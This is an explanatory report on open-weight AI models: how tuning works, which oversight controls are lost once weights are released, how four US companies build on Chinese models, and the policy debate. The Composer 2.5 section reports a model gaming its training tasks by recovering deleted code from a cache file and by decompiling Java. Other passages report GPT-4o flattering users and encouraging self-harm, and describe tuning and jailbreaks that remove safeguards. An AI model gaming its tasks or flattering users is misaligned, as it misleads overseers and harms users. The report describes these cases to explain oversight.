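# Open-weight AI models: who can tune them and what oversight remains

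## What open-weight models are and who can tune them

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and together they determine what it does. Anyone who has them, and hardware large enough to hold them, can run the model without asking its developer, change it, and share the changed version. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and people can use the model only through the developer's service. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's most powerful models are closed. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI put online on 27 July 2026, is open-weight, and so is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The same country, or even the same company, can therefore produce both kinds.

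The strongest open-weight models are now no more than about a year behind the best closed ones. Moonshot AI, in its launch post *Kimi K3* (2026), ranked its model behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but ahead of every other model it tested. Much of the dispute over such releases concerns tuning, which means training an existing model further to change what it knows or how it behaves.

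### What a developer publishes

Developers usually upload the weights to a model hub, a download site such as Hugging Face or ModelScope, along with a licence and the code for running the model. They differ in what else they release. With Kimi K3, Moonshot also released a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, including tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, it did not release the training datasets and described only how it had collected them. Outsiders can therefore run and tune K3 but cannot rebuild it.

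The licence also restricts some commercial use. According to the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), a company that sells access to models and whose group takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially. The licence for the successor model, K3.1 Pro, has a similar condition but lets users modify, tune and redistribute the model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently writing "open weight" rather than "open source".

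The Open Source Initiative, which has long maintained the standard for open-source software, issued a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under it, a developer must let everyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), passed. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and X's Grok did not, because they lacked components or came with incompatible terms. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a page of answers to common questions, presents these results as a learning exercise,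 not as certification.

The definition does not require developers to release all their training data. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that a neural network's data is its source code, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replies that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from its training data, and that a stricter rule would exclude fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing records. The Initiative is right about tuning, since none of the methods described below needs the original data. Schneier's objection is more persuasive for anyone who wants to trace a model's behaviour back to its origin.

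Ai2 has since gone further than the definition requires. It released the Olmo 3 model family (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025) with the training data itself, the code, the training logs and copies of the weights from every stage of training. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights and performs nearly as well as Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 of the same size. It is nearly ninety times smaller than Kimi K3, and nobody has yet released a model of K3's size this completely.

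### How tuning works

Olmo 3 is a good example of how training works because Ai2 documented every stage. A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. During training, a program compares those probabilities with the actual next token. It then calculates how changing each weight would have made that token more likely, and adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction. Pretraining repeats this over a very large amount of general text, about 5.5 trillion tokens for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3.

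Tuning uses the same machinery but starts from weights that someone has already trained. Those starting weights are the base model, the person or organisation doing the work is the tuner, and the result is a tuned model. (Developers often reserve "base" for a model fresh from pretraining. Tuners frequently start from one that already follows instructions, and with Qwen 3 32B they have no choice, since Alibaba released no earlier version.) In the notation of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the base model has weights Φ₀, and the tuner looks for a change ΔΦ so that the new weights Φ₀ + ΔΦ make this sum as large as possible:

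Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎)

Here x is a prompt, yₜ is the token at position t of the text the tuner wants after the prompt, and the sum runs over every token of every example. The result of tuning depends mostly on the x and y that the tuner chooses.

Continued pretraining trains the base model on more raw text, such as court rulings or news in a language it handles badly, without any prompts. The model gets better at predicting such text and picks up its vocabulary and facts. Ai2 did this with its own model in a stage it calls midtraining, using 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge.

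Supervised examples are prompts with finished answers. They mainly shape behaviour, such as the format and tone of a reply and when the model calls a tool or refuses. The answers can be written by people or by another model, and training on another model's outputs is called distillation. Ai2 followed this stage with preference tuning, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one.

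Reinforcement learning does not require example answers. The tuner supplies tasks and a way to score results, such as a programming problem with tests that the code must pass. The model produces attempts, a program scores them, and training raises the probability of whatever the high-scoring attempts contained. Because the model learns from its own attempts, it can learn methods that no example showed it.

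Moonshot made K3.1 Pro largely by running reinforcement learning on K3 across hundreds of domains, though it also replaced some of the model's internal layers. K3.1 Pro scored 5.1% better than the average model on Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions with AI agents, up from 0.9% for K3, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Open Source Initiative has written that open weights on their own limit outsiders to "superficial fine-tuning". K3.1 Pro shows that further training can go deeper than that, though Moonshot was not an outsider and had its own data and training code.

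Ai2 reports that pretraining and the two shorter stages after it took about 47 days on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Training on supervised examples, preference tuning and reinforcement learning took about nine more days. At $2 per chip-hour, the total is $2.75 million, including roughly $440,000 for the last nine days. A tuner can download the result of the first 47 days for free, and one with a narrow purpose can spend much less than Ai2 did on the rest.

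### Low-rank adapters

Memory is a harder constraint than time. Adam, a standard training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, one of recent gradients, which indicate how the weight should change, and one of their squares. Storing these averages triples the memory needed compared with loading the weights alone, according to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). Hu and colleagues, then at Microsoft, found a way to avoid most of this extra memory use.

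Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. The method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each original matrix W untouched and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d and k. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, so the adapter can change every entry, but it can't change them all independently because A first reduces the input to r numbers. B starts as all zeros, so the tuned model is initially identical to the base model. Training changes only A and B.

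An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 67.1 million weights. At rank 16, B and A have 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 weights each, for a total of 262,144, or 0.39% of the original.

Hu and colleagues guessed that a small adapter would be enough because the change a model undergoes in tuning is far simpler than the model itself. Their experiments on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, supported this. A rank of one or two could suffice for matrices whose full rank was 12,288. The tasks were fairly narrow, such as turning questions into database queries and summarising conversations, so the results do not show that a small adapter can hold a large body of new knowledge. A tuner who needs more capacity can raise the rank, and at full rank the method is roughly equivalent to training every weight.

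Training memory for GPT-3 fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Each adapter took up 35 megabytes, so storing the base model and a hundred adapters required about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. A user can add BA to W once, after which the tuned model runs exactly as fast as the base model, or keep the adapter as a separate file and swap it for another.

### Why size still matters

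The remaining 350 gigabytes hold GPT-3 itself. An adapter reduces the number of weights a tuner trains, but the tuner still has to load the whole base model, and the largest open-weight models are now much larger than GPT-3. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Moonshot publishes K3 in a 4-bit format, and Willison puts the actual download at 1.56 terabytes. Training needs memory on top of that. Tuning every weight at 16 bits, with Adam's two averages, would bring the total to 16.8 terabytes, plus room for the intermediate results of each calculation. The same calculation for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 gives 42 gigabytes, which fits on one H100.

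K3 is a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. It has 896 blocks and uses 16 per token, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. About 104 billion weights are active for any one token. This saves computation but hardly any memory, since the next token may need different blocks. Moonshot AI recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do this work.

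That advice is for serving many customers efficiently, not a minimum requirement. In July 2025, Willison (2025) relayed a developer's report that K3's predecessor, K2, with a trillion weights at 4 bits each, ran at a usable speed on two desktop Macs. But running a model is much easier than tuning it. K3 is not an extreme outlier in size. Country News' *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model* puts two other Chinese models, Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion weights each.

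### Three routes to a tuned model

A tuner can download the weights and train them on their own or rented machines. Nobody has to approve the job, and the developer never learns of it.

Hosted tuning lets people tune an open-weight model without having their own hardware. A provider keeps the model loaded on its servers and trains it on examples or tasks that the tuner sends in. The provider can see the job and may refuse it. Refusal does little to stop someone from tuning a small model, because they can download the same weights and train them at home. It is more effective for a model as large as K3, which few people can tune anywhere else.

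Some closed providers also offer an interface for tuning their own models. To the customer this looks much like hosted tuning, but the provider holds the only copy of the weights, before and after tuning. If it refuses a job, nobody else can do it, and it can switch off a tuned model months later. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that tuning through such an interface can still override safeguards, meaning anything intended to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that several of the experiments showing how tuning defeats safeguards used these interfaces. They count monitoring the interfaces among a provider's tools.

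### Who can do it

Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and at Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models itself. They sort the people who might use or misuse such a model into four groups:

- Ordinary users do not change weights. They run models with existing software and may try published jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.
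- Skilled developers have a single machine, possibly with several chips in it, and public tools for adapters and other kinds of tuning.
- Professional teams have the engineering capacity to tune all of a model's weights and to build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data of their own, and money and computing power comparable to a developer's.

Based on the arithmetic above, a skilled developer can tune either size of Olmo 3 with an adapter, while tuning K3 requires at least a professional team. Tse and colleagues likewise expect the danger from malicious tuning of the very largest models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

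These groups can share models with one another, though. If one team strips the safeguards from a model and uploads the result to a hub, ordinary users can download and run it without knowing how to tune a model. Adapters make this even easier, because anyone who already has the base model needs only a small extra file. Useful work spreads in the same way, such as a model tuned for a language that large developers neglect, and companies also build products on tuned open-weight models. But few people can run a model as large as an altered K3 at home, so it reaches ordinary users only if a company agrees to host it. The developer cannot give one group access while keeping another out.

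### What a closed provider controls

A closed provider can choose its customers and has other controls. Casper et al. and Tse et al. describe much the same set of controls.

| Control | What a closed provider can do | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Check who customers are, cap their usage, ban them | Ends for downloaded copies |
| Monitoring | Watch requests for signs of misuse | Ends for downloaded copies |
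| Filters | Block dangerous requests and answers with separate programs | Users can switch them off |
| Usage rules | Close the accounts of people who break them | Licence terms remain, with no account to close |
| Patches | Correct the model for everyone at once | Only those who install the new version benefit |
| Withdrawal | Take the model offline or restore an older one | Ends: copies stay in circulation |

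Two of OpenAI's models illustrate the difference in the last row. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done so with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Patches have a similar weakness, because a user can keep running an old version after its developer has discovered a serious flaw, as Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, pointed out in GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026).

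The developer keeps these controls over its own service but loses them over the copies. Moonshot sells access to K3 from its own servers, where it can still check accounts and filter requests. Other companies that host the model can do the same for their customers; Willison counted seven offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the weights. A developer can also keep the controls for longer through staged release, opening access in steps and testing between them before it publishes the weights. After that, the only safeguard sure to come with every copy is whatever the developer trained into the weights, such as refusing certain requests, and a tuner can train against that too.

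## How Cursor, Harvey, Airbnb and DoorDash use open models

Many businesses now build on open-weight models that others trained, and enough is public about four American companies to show how they do it. Cursor and Harvey have described their own tuning in some detail. Most public information about Airbnb and DoorDash comes from a report that the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) released on 20 November. All four use Chinese base models. The committees attribute such choices to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and to the lack of an American open-weight model that can compete on price and quality.

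The committees investigated for seven months. They collected documents, written answers and internal evaluation records from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, and all three companies also briefed them. The two Republican chairmen who led the work want Chinese models out of federal systems and argue for this in their foreword. The committees' facts about each company come largely from the company itself, which had reasons to stress how careful it was.

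### Cursor

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI. In March 2026 it had more than a million daily users and about 50,000 business customers, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Much of its service ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell competing coding tools. That month Cursor launched a model under its own name, Composer 2, and charged a tenth as much per token as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6.

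Composer 2 is Cursor's tuned version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has just over a trillion weights. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor chose K2.5 over DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. K2.5 scored highest on a test of programming facts that earlier Composer models had needed to look up, with 83.2% against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek did best on the other two tests, which measured how well a model could keep track of a file through a long series of edits and how well it predicted the text of Cursor's private code. Cursor's researchers still preferred K2.5 for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on their systems. All three tests concern coding, and safety is not among the stated reasons for the choice.

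Cursor began by continuing the model's pretraining on a large body of text, mostly code, and briefly training it on supervised examples. It then used reinforcement learning in environments that closely copied real Cursor sessions, where the model could read and edit files, search the code and run commands. The model earned rewards for code that was correct, concise and well engineered. Cursor trained all the weights instead of using an adapter. When the model developed unwanted habits, such as leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments, the researchers added rewards to discourage them.

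How much did this improve K2.5? It depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's own figure | Composer 2, run by Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

CursorBench is Cursor's private benchmark, drawn from its own engineers' coding sessions. The tasks are vaguely worded and large, with a median solution that changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests. Keeping the tasks private prevents the answers from leaking into anyone's training data, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurement to check Cursor's reported 25-point gain. The test also resembles the tasks Composer 2 trained on.

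SWE-bench Multilingual is a public benchmark that consists mostly of isolated bugs. Cursor's tuned model scores 8.6 points higher than K2.5 when K2.5 runs in Cursor's harness, the software that gives a model its tools and passes results back to it. The gain is 0.7 points over Moonshot's own figure for K2.5, and Cursor's researchers describe the two models as similar on this test. Tuning most likely made K2.5 much better at the work Cursor's customers do but did little to change its ability to fix small, well-described bugs.

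#### How the base became public

Cursor's launch post did not mention Kimi. Within about two days, outsiders identified Kimi as the base model, reportedly from a model name visible in a web address that the software used. The House committees credit an independent developer, while The Decoder credits Moonshot's employees. The committees' version fits the record better, because Moonshot first commented publicly in response to reports that were already circulating.

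In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts models and training jobs. Moonshot and Fireworks therefore knew which base model Composer 2 used, but Cursor had not told the customers paying for it. Aman Sanger, one of Cursor's founders, called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base model next time.

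Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, estimated that the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of Composer 2's training and Cursor's own work for the rest. The Decoder reports this as a share of pretraining, so it is not certain what he was counting. Cursor published a chart for the next version, Composer 2.5, which BestHub interprets in *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* as showing 85% Cursor's own computing, 7.5% from Kimi K2 and 7.5% from K2.5. If both figures cover all training, Cursor added about three times the base's computing for Composer 2 and nearly six times for 2.5.

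Nobody outside the companies can verify those shares. Even if they are exact, they do not measure how much of the finished model's knowledge or behaviour comes from Moonshot. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing just to generate attempts, and it only works if the model can already solve some of the tasks. Composer 2 got both that starting ability and its architecture from K2.5.

#### Composer 2.5 and the move away from Kimi

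Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* names K2.5 as the starting point, as the company had promised. It also describes behaviour that arose during Cursor's own training run, so no test of K2.5 could have revealed it. Some training tasks required the model to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and recovered the deleted function's signature from it. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught both tricks with monitoring tools, and it was the company best placed to catch them because it ran the training.

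In November the committees revealed that Anysphere "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models*. This wording commits the company to very little. Politics was probably not the only motive, since Anysphere would have less need of Moonshot's model if it had a strong one of its own. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought Anysphere in August for about $60 billion in shares. Cursor had already announced with Composer 2.5 that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing.

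### Harvey

Harvey sells AI software to law firms. According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, OpenAI is one of Harvey's investors, and for years Harvey sent customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On 20 August 2026 it introduced Tenet, a tuned version of Kimi K3, and unlike Cursor, it named the base model at once.

Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes training a model on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments. Each contains a short request like one a partner might send, a file of client documents, and a marking scheme written by experts. The relevant issues are scattered across several documents, so the model has to search the file, read, and draft something a lawyer could review. An attempt can take more than a thousand steps.

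Another model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, graded each attempt. The reward combined the share of criteria met, the number of legal issues resolved and a bonus for perfect work. Harvey and Fireworks sampled eight attempts at each assignment and trained the model towards those that did better than the others. They used synthetic, public and expert-written data. Harvey says it used no customer data.

The two companies trained a rank-64 adapter across the whole of K3, using about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips over two months, or up to 216,000 chip-hours. Even at the $2 an hour that Ai2 assumed for an older chip, that would cost about $430,000, not including pay for any lawyers who wrote or checked assignments.

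Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, only 24 days before Harvey announced Tenet. Either Harvey and Fireworks had the weights before the public did, or the two months include earlier trial runs. Harvey does not say which. If they had early access, they were already using the weights commercially before the public release, when a developer can still impose conditions.

#### Measuring Tenet's gains

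Harvey's main test is its own Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which is public except for a set of tasks held back for scoring. A model passes a task only if it meets every criterion. Tenet passed 19.7% of the held-back tasks, compared with 10.8% for untuned K3, according to Plushcap's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work*, a summary of a Fireworks article.

Harvey and Fireworks both say Tenet passes "almost twice as many" tasks, but a small improvement on individual criteria could produce that gain. The average task has about 50 criteria, and a model must meet all of them to pass. Suppose for simplicity that every task had exactly 50 criteria and that a model met each one independently with probability p. It would then pass a task with probability p⁵⁰. A pass rate of 10.8% corresponds to p = 95.6%, and one of 19.7% to p = 96.8%, so meeting about one more criterion in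 a hundred could nearly double the pass rate. Real criteria are neither independent nor equally hard, so these values of p are not estimates of Tenet's accuracy. A law firm may still reasonably care about the pass rate, because a memo with one serious omission can be useless.

The baseline is a larger problem. Harvey ran Tenet itself, with a small addition to the standard harness, but took K3's score from Vals, a company that tests models. Moonshot reports on its Kimi website that Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, got 26.7% for untuned K3 using a different harness. That is higher than Tenet's score, though the two results aren't comparable because the graders differed too. The two scores for untuned K3 differ by almost 16 points, compared with the gain of about nine points that Harvey reports from two months of training.

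The same thing happens on APEX Agents, a test from the data company Mercor. K3 scored 58.8% in Mercor's published results and 67.5% in Harvey's own harness, without any tuning. Harvey discloses this, but it mainly compares Tenet's score in that harness with other models' published scores, so part of Tenet's lead on this test comes from the harness.

On LAB Contracts, an extension of LAB to in-house contract work, Harvey reports that its model scored higher than any other and two percentage points above K3. The held-back set has 50 tasks, so two points is one task. On the hard part of PRBench, a professional-reasoning test by Scale AI, the score rose from 36.0% to 36.8%, which Harvey says is not statistically significant. Overall, the evidence supports a real improvement in long legal assignments and little change in legal knowledge, but it does not support a precise figure for the improvement.

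Mercor ran one test independently, using 100 private legal tasks. Harvey gave it access to Tenet but did not see the tasks or the individual scores. This is the closest thing to an outside check in any of the four cases, but the test mainly measures whether Tenet kept K3's legal knowledge, and Mercor had also helped build Tenet's training data. Every benchmark in Harvey's write-up concerns legal work, so none would show whether tuning had made the model easier to misuse.

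Harvey calls Tenet a research preview and lists moving from research to production among its next steps, although The Next Web wrote that Harvey was using Chinese weights for privileged client work. Harvey has also tuned Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to extract information from large sets of contracts, and a small Qwen model to memorise a law firm's past cases, using invented cases for the experiment. With real cases, the weights would contain confidential client information, so the firm would have good reason never to publish them.

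### Airbnb

Airbnb's use of Alibaba's Qwen model became public in October 2025, when its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company was "relying a lot" on it. The committees cited his remark when they opened their investigation in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to the House committees, one of these models summarises about 250,000 customer-support cases and calls a day.

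Airbnb runs its own copies of the model on American servers, so it can summarise a call without sending anything to Alibaba. The common worry about data going to China applies instead to chatbot apps and services that a Chinese company operates. The summaries could still be poor, and a support agent who reads one may never look at the original conversation, so an omission could affect a refund or a complaint without anyone noticing.

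Airbnb chose the model and was responsible for testing it. The committees could demand Airbnb's records, but an ordinary researcher cannot. Anyone can download and test a standard Qwen model, which would reveal something about Airbnb's version but not what the customisation changed. The public learned from Chesky's remark that Airbnb was using Qwen somewhere in customer service, but a guest could not tell from it whether Qwen had summarised their call.

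### DoorDash

In early July 2026 Andy Fang, co-founder of the food-delivery company DoorDash, posted that it had added Kimi K2.6 to an internal code-review system, where it did better than American models alone, according to *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site 观察者网. On 31 July the committee chairmen wrote to DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu. They asked for a list of every Chinese model the company used and all the security tests it had run on them, and for a briefing from the responsible staff in August.

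The answers covered much more than code review. The House committees found that DoorDash had approved 25 families of Chinese models for use. Not all 25 were necessarily running, though Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes several as both authorised and deployed. Still, a company that approves 25 families has a standing procedure for adopting such models, not just one team trying out Kimi.

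DoorDash told the committees that it checks both the files it downloads and the models' outputs. The file checks can uncover malicious code packaged with the weights, and the output checks can uncover bad answers to the questions someone thought to ask. These are reasonable precautions against known problems, but the committees worry more about a model that behaves differently in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect, and neither check rules that out. 观察者网 notes that nobody has shown that hidden back doors are common in Chinese models.

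DoorDash estimated that replacing one model would take six months. It can download another open-weight model in an afternoon, but a business builds instructions, tests and other software around a particular model's quirks and has to redo much of that work for the next one. The committees treat such delays as evidence of dependence on China. However, a closed model would be at least as hard to replace, and its provider could also retire it before the six months were up.

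DoorDash publicly replied to the letter that it supports American leadership in AI and wants the benefits to reach the whole economy, not just the largest companies. In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese industry experts called the request politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and its experts are no more neutral than the two chairmen. Their warning about costs is still plausible, since the committees also list cost among the reasons companies adopt these models.

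### How much businesses use open models

These four companies are a poor sample of those that use open models. Chesky's interview and Fang's post brought Airbnb and DoorDash to Congress's attention, and Cursor's base model had already been reported when the letters went out. Companies that used Qwen without saying so received no letter. The investigation may also have made other companies less willing to talk about the models they use.

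The broader figures each count something different. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads by April 2026, according to Fedasiuk's *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face. Downloads are a poor measure of use because an automated system may fetch the same file every time it restarts, while Airbnb could download a model once and use it for a quarter of a million cases a day. Many of the derived models are probably experiments that hardly anyone runs.

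Fedasiuk also writes that Chinese models went from 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. Nobody can count the world's AI workloads, since many run on private machines. Shares like this come from routers, services such as OpenRouter that pass a customer's request to the model the customer selects. A router can count every token it handles, but its customers are unusual in that they tend to be developers who compare models and switch often. Cheap open-weight models suit them well. A large company with a direct contract for Claude or GPT doesn't need a router, so its use doesn't appear in the router's figures.

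Data on business spending give open models a much smaller share. The two pictures are compatible, because open models are cheap. Suppose that open models handle 30% of all tokens and cost a tenth as much per token as closed ones, which is the price ratio between Composer 2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their share of spending would be

(0.30 × 0.1) / (0.30 × 0.1 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 4%.

Token counts indicate how much work open models do, and spending indicates who earns money from AI, so quoting either number alone as "adoption" is misleading.

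Neither number includes companies that run the weights on their own servers. Airbnb can produce its 250,000 daily summaries without using a router or paying Alibaba, and spend the money on servers and staff instead. Cursor's use of open models is also hard to see in spending data, because its customers pay for a product called Composer, which a survey would probably record as spending on Cursor. So the true share of open models is probably higher than spending data suggest, but nobody knows by how much. The evidence supports little more than the committees' own conclusion that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy and that much of the use is "hard to track".

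The Trump administration is considering a rule that would make American companies publicly disclose which Chinese models they use, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. The rule is meant to discourage the use of these models without banning them. Such a rule would have forced Cursor to name Kimi in March. But it would cover only Chinese models, so customers would still have no right to know when a product runs on a tuned American or European model.

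## The case for releasing weights freely

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on 24 July 2026 by 25 companies and organisations, urged American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, the French developer Mistral and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, which left Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

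The debut of Kimi K3 triggered the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). At the time, the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. The signatories present open weights as a source of American strength, and their letter does not contain the word "China". Yet the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Cursor, Harvey, Airbnb and DoorDash build on them.

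### Access, competition and control

The signatories begin with the history of open-source software. In the 1980s its pioneers rejected the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code, and open-source software now supports most of the internet. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a programmer can read source code but can't read a table of weights in the same way. The comparison is stronger on economics, because a startup, hospital or university can begin with a finished model instead of paying to train one.

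An organisation can also avoid paying for more capability than it needs. The signatories want organisations to save the most powerful models for the hardest problems and use cheaper, specialised ones for everything else, including work like Airbnb's support summaries. Researchers benefit too, because they can modify and study an open-weight model more freely than a closed one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said that losing the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

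The argument from competition applies to hosts as well as developers. Any company with enough hardware may host an open-weight model if the licence allows it, so several can sell the same model and undercut one another. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, said that Chinese models could put pressure on prices (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Cursor's experience supports this, since Kimi K2.5 allowed it to undercut Anthropic with a model of its own.

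However, this competition lasts only as long as someone pays to train strong models and then gives them away. The signatories ask the government to help by expanding access to computing power for startups and researchers and by investing in shared datasets, tools and tests, but they don't explain who would pay to train a model the size of K3.

Customers also gain control over their data and what they build. A company that runs a model on its own servers does not have to send documents to anyone, and no provider can retire the version it has tuned. The signatories describe this as protection against lock-in to one supplier. The protection is only partial, since DoorDash expects that replacing a single open-weight model would take six months.

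The letter's last argument is about safety. The signatories write that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If much of the economy depends on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. Open weights let many more people test a model, find its flaws and develop safeguards for it.

The argument is convincing for outages, because no single company can switch off every copy of an open-weight model. It is weaker for defects, because a popular base model can also be a single point of failure. A flaw in Qwen, for example, could persist in many of the models derived from it, and nobody could correct them all.

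Nvidia and the other signatories concede much of this. They call the risks of open weights "real and distinct". They acknowledge that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They disagree only with the view that prohibition is the right response.

### Ownership and liberty

Some supporters care less about price than about who owns the technology. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that open weights are the only way for an AI to be truly the user's property. Otherwise, a company lets people use its model for a while, on terms it can tighten. Alexander suggests that if AI becomes central to the economy, this could decide whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

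The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the greatest danger in a government that restricts how the industry develops and favors one kind of model over another. In its view, a variety of models that people can adapt and run themselves makes it harder for officials to interfere with access to information or services.

Open weights protect users better against companies than against governments, because a company cannot take back a downloaded model but a government can still punish people for using it. Ownership in Alexander's sense is realistic mainly for small models, since nearly everyone who uses one as large as Kimi K3 will be a customer of some host. Those customers can still switch hosts and keep the same model, which a Claude user in a dispute with Anthropic may not be able to do.

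Alexander states the ownership argument sympathetically but is neutral on the policy. He thinks free release probably won't last, because criminals will use open-weight models for hacking and governments will respond with bans. He still opposes spending political effort on a ban now, because he thinks the best closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, which would give their developers some time to warn of a danger and prepare for it. He also expects the first serious harms to be small enough for society to survive but large enough to make politicians act.

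Alexander acknowledges that this reasoning could fail because bioterrorism is so rare. AI could go from helping an attacker slightly to helping enormously without anyone attempting an attack in between, so no small disaster would serve as a warning. He considers this less likely than a gradual rise in attacks, and expects hacking to get the public's attention anyway.

### Dependence and the Fable 5 export controls

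In June 2026 the American government gave supporters of open weights an example of what depending on a closed model can mean. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it to defend computer systems.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Fable or Mythos. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models that day for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

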